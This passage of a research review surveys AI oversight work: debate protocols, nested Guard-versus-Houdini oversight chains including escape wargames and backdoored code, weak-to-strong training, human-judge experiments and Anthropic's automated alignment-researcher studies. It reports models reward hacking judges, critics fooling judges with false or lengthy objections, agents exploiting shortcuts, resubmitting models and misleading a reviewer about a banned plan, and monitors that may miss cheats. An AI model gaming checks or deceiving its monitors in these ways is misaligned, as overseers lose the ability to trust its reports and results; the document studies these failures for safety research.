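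To win with a true claim, an honest Alice has to know the answer to every part of her argument, and the argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the parts change the conclusion only a little. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof where every one of *q* steps has to hold, *ρ* is *q*.

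Without stability, Bob could defeat a true argument by expressing a little doubt about each of its parts. This is the safer kind of failure, because Alice loses some true arguments but the protocol does not accept false ones more often.

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

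### Results from late 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol in which Bob can object to the structure of an argument. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to individual parts, in which case Alice loses, or choose a part to debate further.

They used the example of an AI agent doing social science. Alice says that a claim is sound because most papers in the field support it. If she says that two-thirds of them do when the majority does not, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check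 all 50 to rule that out.

For a simple count like this, the chance that one random check exposes a false conclusion is the number of parts that must be false divided by the number that Alice says are true. The table applies this to four arguments. The last is an invented example from alignment research, in which Alice says that 200 of 10,000 transcripts show deception.

| Argument | Parts Alice says are true | Parts that must be false if the conclusion is | Chance that one random check finds one |
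|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers agree, and Alice counts 66 | 66 | 17 | 26% |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and Alice counts 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof hold | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fewer than 5% of 10,000 transcripts show deception | 9,800 | 300 | 3.1% |

When parts have parts of their own, the chances of catching a lie at each level are multiplied together. If *ρ* is 4 at each of three levels, one debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. If every claim splits into 99 parts, there are about 970,000 smallest claims, so running the debates is far less work than checking every claim.

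The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions and for a Bob whose best strategy depends on Alice's. In the newer protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but not any pattern in how they reach them, so further progress would require a theory of how people judge.

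These proofs show that good strategies exist, but not that AI systems will learn them in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied this learning process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They suspect that future AI systems will outdo people mostly by having learned more about the world, rather than by solving problems that are hard in the worst case. In their model, the debaters don't know at first what will convince the judge. They debate a series of questions, and after each one they receive only the judge's verdict, not the correct answer.

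Lechner and colleagues found problems of this kind that competing debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters solve after a fixed number of mistakes. In the cooperative version, Bob raises objections in good faith to help the judge reach the truth. Assuming good faith is risky when the systems' honesty is in question, which is why Irving and colleagues had made their debaters compete.

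Lechner and colleagues also considered a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary learning from examples, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate can fall towards 1%. In debate, the error rate can remain many times higher than the judge's own. For some problems that debaters could learn with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. Lechner and colleagues constructed these problems to prove the point, and real ones may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts. Still, the original theorem depends more on a perfect judge than it appears to.

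### A chain of overseers

The plan for iterated alignment needs a whole series of successful supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of such a series. A Houdini tries to get past oversight, and a Guard, usually a weaker model, tries to stop it. Each has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

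1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

where *E*_H and *E*_G are the two ratings. A Guard whose rating is 400 points below the Houdini's wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's skill at a game rises in a straight line with its general ability, between a floor where it can't play and a ceiling where it can't improve. They measured general ability by a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers, and had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer.

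Nested scalable oversight is a chain in which a trusted model, the Guard, oversees a slightly stronger one, the Houdini. If the Guard wins, the stronger model becomes the trusted Guard for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

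The best number of steps depends on who would win if the Guard and the Houdini had equal general ability, and more steps are not always better. The table applies the model's formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that each player's skill rises one point for each point of general ability.

| Guard's advantage at equal general ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
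| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

If the Guard has no advantage, a single step is best, because each extra step is another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues showed that when the Guard has a large advantage, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 2,000 points, that would be 11 or 12 steps. The benefit of small steps therefore depends on finding a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

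In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, models improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code they improved faster as Houdinis, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

These percentages are poor forecasts for real AI development. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and the theoretical model treats every step as independent of the others. It also assumes that an AI is trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it, though catching an AI misbehaving would more naturally show that it is untrustworthy.

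### Whether supervisors keep up

In the chain model, a Guard is only as capable as an earlier generation. Some defenders of assisted supervision expect a smaller capability gap. They suggest training one network both to propose plans and to answer people's questions about what those plans would do. Both tasks draw on the same experience, so whatever the planner learns about the world is available to the supervisor too.

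Critics give an example in which people and their AI supervisor learn to judge plans that run for a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm appears only much later, and the supervisor approves it. Defenders ask what could teach the planner to foresee events years ahead without also teaching the supervisor. If the planner improved by reasoning more carefully or running experiments, a supervisor in the same network could use the same reasoning and results.

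In the chain model, the Guard would then have the same general ability as the Houdini, and the outcome would depend on which has the advantage at equal ability. But defenders accept that the planner might use a fact that the supervisor knows but leaves out of its answers, and that a model might behave well in training and pursue other aims later. A supervisor that shares a network with the planner could also share its mistakes. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect supervisors to become more capable than to expect them to tell people everything they know.

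### Which alignment research fits the theorems

Taken together, the results on debate assume that the question splits into parts the AI systems can answer, that the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes in those parts, and that the judge is right about the smallest parts. Some alignment research comes close to meeting these conditions.

In the transcript example, Alice reports that 200 of 10,000 transcripts show deception and concludes that the rate is below 5%. To check this, a judge would need to read a random sample of about 97 of the 9,800 she calls honest. If her conclusion were false, the judge would find a misreported transcript with 95% probability. This works as long as people can recognise deception in a transcript, which they often can with current models. Repeated experiments and large sets of test results have a similar structure. The method also depends on how far Alice's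 count is from the 5% threshold. If she reported 499 deceptive transcripts, one error could overturn her conclusion, and sampling would be almost useless.

Mathematical proofs fail the stability condition because one false step ruins them. Debate is often unnecessary for them, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Checking whether code does what a paper describes falls in between. One bug can be fatal, but if the other debater can find it, the judge only needs to check that part of the code.

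The overall safety assessment fits the formal results worst. Stability gives some protection against pieces of evidence that are wrong together, because the definition allows for any pattern of errors. But it requires the evidence to be very accurate. If *ρ* is 4, an assessment that has to be right 99% of the time needs every piece of evidence to be right 99.75% of the time. If all the evidence assumes a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, the guarantee allows the conclusion to be wrong up to 40% of the time.

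The smallest questions are also a problem, because some will still be fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current protocols assume a single person can answer each one clearly and correctly. If that assumption fails, a debate can lead the judge to the right question and still end in the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues expected that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate can achieve. They regarded whether people reach that level as an empirical question.

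## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger models

Researchers can test human judges on questions that the researchers can answer but the judges can't. A stronger AI system helps the judges by criticising an answer, discussing it with them or debating it with another system, and researchers count how often the judges end up right. In some experiments a weaker AI model replaces the human judge, which is quicker and cheaper. Many experiments also include a comparison called consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent.

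### Results from before 2025

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques also helped people find flaws in computer code. Their critic outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that model critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

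The first debate experiments used reading comprehension questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. Short debates between people did not help the judges much. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could help weaker judges on the same kind of question.

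These gains may have come largely from debaters quoting the hidden passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem, and found smaller and less consistent benefits. This result is relevant to alignment research because reviewers usually have the paper, code and data but need help interpreting them.

### People checking answers with AI help

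In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people answered hard questions better with a language model's help than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Their less encouraging explanation for the 2022 result is that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy beats either the person or the model alone, but it stops working when the model knows everything the person knows.

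Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects few people know, such as contract law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to an older GPT model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its first answers were right on three of the four questions. People scored about 55% unaided and 71% after the conversation, below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the model's first answer.

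Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group relied less on the model and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. But they scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, which was not a clear improvement. In a second experiment, people searched the web to check longer answers by GPT-4. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not the model had guided their search.

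Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind achieved a better result by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

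The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy where the fact-checker was right but lowered it where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. The best method showed only the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did not lower it where it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

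About 167 verdicts were still wrong. Roughly 125 of them were on sentences that no person reviewed, because the fact-checker was confident about them. Sending people the uncertain cases therefore does little to correct confident mistakes, and it would not stop a system from reporting high confidence to avoid review.

The help also stopped improving people's accuracy as they gained experience. In a later round, their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

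### People judging debates between AI models

The largest recent test of debate with human judges had 507 participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, debated claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected mistakes or only confirmed what people already thought.

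Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong about four times in ten on questions with only two possible answers. Confident verdicts were more reliable. Of the 28% that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three-quarters were right.

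Combining judges also helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Debate also beat consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested human judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19. The judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. Those who already held mainstream views benefited most, although they may have needed less help than the others.

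In both experiments, the debaters argued as instructed and had not been trained to persuade human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. Its 369 judges read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had been rewritten to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or a strong first impression, with the facts of the story unchanged.

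The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would name the culprit 60% of the time after a plain debate, a shift of that size in favour of the innocent suspect would lower that to about 51%. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training debaters on human verdicts could produce more effective tricks.

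The table applies the earlier review rule to these accuracy figures, assuming that judges are equally accurate about true and false claims and that 5% of the proposals submitted for review are sound.

| Judges and task | Accuracy | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Sound share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person after a debate on an unfamiliar scientific topic | 57.6% | 1.4 | 7% |
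| Several people's votes after such a debate, weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 1.9 | 9% |
| One person after questioning a model on law, medicine or Lojban | 71% | 2.4 | 11% |
| People and an AI fact-checker sharing the work | 91.3% | 10.5 | 36% |

Even the last of these is far below the multiplier of 171 that reviewers would need for 90% of the accepted work to be sound. The comparison is harsh, because these judges were members of the public who spent minutes on questions chosen to be outside their knowledge. Alignment researchers would know far more and could take days, but they would also face harder questions, and nobody has measured their accuracy on those.

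### Weaker AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that weak AI models don't respond to debate as people do. If they did, researchers could run thousands of experiments without recruiting anyone. The same debates raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other models, the change in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The larger models were far more accurate than the human judges because they could answer many of the questions correctly before the debate began. Therefore, even an AI judge that is more accurate than people can be a poor guide to whether debate helps them.

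Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

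Where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. When debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, which is the kind of improvement review needs most. A single critique produced almost all of this improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

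Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss each debate, after giving some judges true information about the topic and others false information. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier argument that copies of one model are poor at checking one another.

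### Training on a weaker supervisor's verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit those mistakes. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, as expected from the earlier argument about approval.

A strong model may still outperform the weak supervisor that trains it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The larger model almost always did better than its supervisor, probably because it had already learned the task in its earlier training and the labels only had to show it which task to do.

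Burns and colleagues measured the effect by the performance gap recovered, which as a formula is

PGR = (result − weak score) ÷ (ceiling − weak score).

The weak score is the supervisor's own, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers.

With the widest gap between the two models, the typical PGR on 22 language tasks was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers changed the training so that the strong model could keep its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the PGR was usually only about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

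Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of iterated alignment, in which each model labelled training data for a slightly larger one. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, where having a small model supervise a much larger one directly had worked badly. In early tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

Researchers have since used debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to persuade it with wrong ones, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a critique before deciding. The judge's verdicts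 then stayed reliable for much longer.

At its best, the model was right on 72.63% of new problems without debate, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% when it trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues used the score without debate as the floor and reported that debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This figure differs slightly from the PGR that Burns and colleagues defined, which takes the weak judge's own score on the problems, here 66.70%, as the floor. With that floor, debate recovers 8.04 of 10.60 points, or about 0.76, and training without debate recovers about 0.56. PGR figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of floor. Debate improved accuracy by about two points whichever floor is used, and Kenton and colleagues gave more weight to the model staying near its peak accuracy than to debate raising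 that peak.

Debate training also gave the critic a new way to cheat. In early runs, it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although that can leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed partly because the problems in that experiment were easier.

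AI developers may not yet rely on these oversight methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using them in production.

### Five limits on human supervisors

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems. They name five limits on that judgement:

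- biased judgement that changes with the context
- values that differ between people and are open to dispute
- limited attention, and a limited amount of work that people can get through
- limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- limited expertise for verifying a system's work.

The experiments with human judges have mostly studied bias and lack of expertise. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of rhetoric, and Recchia and colleagues found that people grew more confident in wrong answers. Nearly all the experiments had people work outside their expertise. But the results may not carry over to judging long pieces of research. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that psychologists have studied biases for decades but have rarely applied the findings to how people evaluate open-ended text.

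There is much less evidence about attention. Jain and colleagues found that people's accuracy changes with practice, but their participants worked for only a few hours at a time, and each sentence was a separate task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known research on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute points out that an auditor who watches work that is almost all harmless may struggle to stay alert for the rare failure, and it would like to see experiments on this problem.

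None of these experiments measured the effect of disputed values, because each question had one right answer. Even the study of controversial claims dealt with disputed facts rather than values. The experiments also didn't ask people to work out what would have happened if an AI system had acted differently, which a reviewer may need to do to tell whether a safety measure made a difference.

### Questions without an answer key

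In January 2026, Leike reported that his team had spent a good part of a year on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team could measure progress only on fuzzy tasks for which it had labels, meaning answers to score against. Its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help much on those particular tasks, so methods that work by improving the reasoning couldn't help much either.

If that is right, the result provides little evidence about whether the methods would work on alignment research, where reasoning should matter a great deal. A suitable test is hard to find. Experts can easily label tasks when they agree on the answer at a glance, but reasoning adds little to such tasks. When a question needs long reasoning and experts still disagree, nobody can label it reliably.

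The other experiments avoid this difficulty by using questions with settled answers. They can compare two forms of oversight fairly and expose unexpected failures, such as the critic that won by writing too much. A method that fails when people know the answer is unlikely to do better when they don't. Success is weaker evidence, partly because the answer key also helps researchers get the method working. Burns and colleagues found that using correct answers to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on preference prediction and by 15 on language tasks. A developer without an answer key could not choose the stopping point this way.

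A settled answer also means that somebody has already worked it out. The strong models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the models' knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to draw out. Similarly, the human judges in the debate experiments lacked facts that specialists already had, so a good debater could supply those facts. There may be no specialist who knows whether Agent N+1 is scheming, and no fact that would settle the question.

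AISI assumes in its research agenda that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even if people can't see it immediately. That is reasonable for alignment research too, since there is a fact about whether Agent N+1 is scheming. But an experimenter can't score a judge's verdict until somebody knows the answer.

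## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In some alignment research, a score shows whether a method worked. Anthropic chose problems of this kind for two studies published in 2026, in which copies of Claude proposed methods, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. The agents worked on one open problem in the April study and on ten known alignment failures in the August study.

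### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. The agents had to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak and strong models were small models from the open Qwen family, with half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a training run took less than two hours. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

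Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23, a respectable result given that Burns and colleagues almost never got above 0.2 on a similar task. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total. This cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while the two people would have worked about 112 hours at eight hours a day. The people were also tuning existing methods, but the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. However, a developer can buy another 800 agent-hours far more easily than it can hire more alignment researchers.

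Each agent had its own isolated workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned only a score. The researchers did not tell the agents how to organise their work. In early trials, a fixed sequence of idea, plan, code and full training run had given worse results, because it kept agents from trying a small experiment first.

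The researchers did give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their final PGR was almost three times the human result, but well short of the 0.97 reached by agents with directions.

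### A method the agents found

One of the simpler methods scored 0.68. The weak model labels every training example and gives its confidence in each label. The method first trains the strong model for two passes over the half of the examples whose labels the weak model is most confident in. It then trains for three passes over all the examples, with each adjustment to the model half as large as before.

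Suppose the weak model labels 90% of the confident half correctly and 60% of the rest (these figures are invented). Ordinary training mixes the two halves, so 25% of the labels are wrong from the start. With the agents' method, only 10% are wrong while the strong model is first learning the task. It has already learned the task fairly well before it trains on the doubtful labels, and the smaller adjustments limit the effect of the wrong ones.

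Some higher-scoring methods were more elaborate. One that scored 0.93 looked for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separated better answers from worse ones. It then searched for small changes that made the model confident and consistent, so that it chose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared.

### Results on other tasks and on a production model

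The best method's 0.97 probably overstates how well it would do on new data. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the server, so they chose their methods partly by their results on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set closer to a practice set.

Transfer to other tasks is therefore better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

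The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. It gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that making Sonnet 4 answer with a single letter was too crude a way to draw out its preferences. By their own account, the method they tested had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production, and Anthropic also called the tested method the agents' most effective.

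The production test therefore leaves open whether the best method would work on a commercial model. But the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had, which weakens a larger hope behind the study. If a weak-to-strong method worked on almost any task, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzy research tasks from imperfect human judgements, and this would partly address the core problem. A method that needs retuning for each dataset, with correct answers to check the tuning against, would not help with that problem.

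### Shortcuts the researchers had not predicted

The agents also raised their scores in ways that defeated the purpose of the experiment. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or figured out which AI model had written each program and how reliable that model was. Agents also trained many copies of a model with different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. They learned the correct labels for a few test questions from how the score changed with their submissions.

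Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such shortcuts, but had not predicted any of these. When they repaired the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same shortcuts.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Testing a method on questions somewhat different from those used to develop it is a common safeguard, but it would have missed some of these entries, because the shortcuts on mathematics and code still worked on harder questions of the same kind. Testing a method on a completely different task is a better check.

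Some of the shortcuts were cheating only because of the experiment's purpose. Running a program is an excellent way to find out whether it works, but in this experiment the weak model represented people who can't check a stronger model's work. A method that avoids using the weak model provides no evidence about their situation. These shortcuts could not be detected from the score alone, so someone had to look at how the agents had obtained it.

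### Ten alignment failures

The August study gave agents problems closer to a developer's daily work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce failures such as deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one failure in a small open model for up to 48 hours. The agents could train the model for about half an hour on one processor per attempt, and could not copy good behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model.

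The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the safety gap that a method closed. This share works like the PGR, except that the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. They combined the shares using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90%, 50% and 10% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of about 36%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall.

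The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. The selected methods made the models safer in almost every version of this audit and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

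Two details make these results less impressive. For each failure, the researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve. The methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A capability check was supposed to reject methods that reduced capability, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's edition of the paper describes the methods as "preserving general capability", while another edition says "largely preserving", which fits these figures better.

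### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 AI safety researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had worked in the field for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents passed it after 6.4 hours on average.

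The human researchers, however, wrote down their methods and had no chance to revise them after seeing results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

Picking the best of so many attempts also exaggerates the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. Real methods differ in quality, so the bias would usually be smaller, but it always favours the side with more attempts. The benchmark that the agents never saw avoids this bias because the researchers did not use it to choose the top method.

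The size of the agents' lead over humans on deception depends on whether one compares averages or best results. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used the same central idea, which is to train a model to give the same answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly.

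The study's case for automation is stronger on cost. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while a team of five agents could search for 48 hours for about $960 in model fees, not counting the processors. A developer could therefore run a whole search for roughly as much in model fees as one untested idea from a researcher would cost. The paper suggests dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

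The researchers also tested whether agents do better when a person chooses the research direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea did not help either. It made their methods more varied at first, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

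Before each run, four other AI agents surveyed the published research, so even agents given no human proposal began from human work. The runs therefore do not show that agents can do without human ideas. In the runs on flattery, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. The result also fits with the April study, where different starting directions did help. Those directions were vague and spread the agents over many approaches, while in August the agents converged on one approach wherever they started.

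### Catching cheats by reading transcripts

An AI monitor approved the code for every method in advance, and another searched the agents' records afterwards for cheating. After a review by Claude Opus 4.8, the second monitor's search identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and the paper reports none of them among its methods.

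The true number of cheats could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some. The agents often stated their intentions in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not. The final reviewer, Opus 4.8, was the same model that powered the agents, so it could have shared their blind spots.

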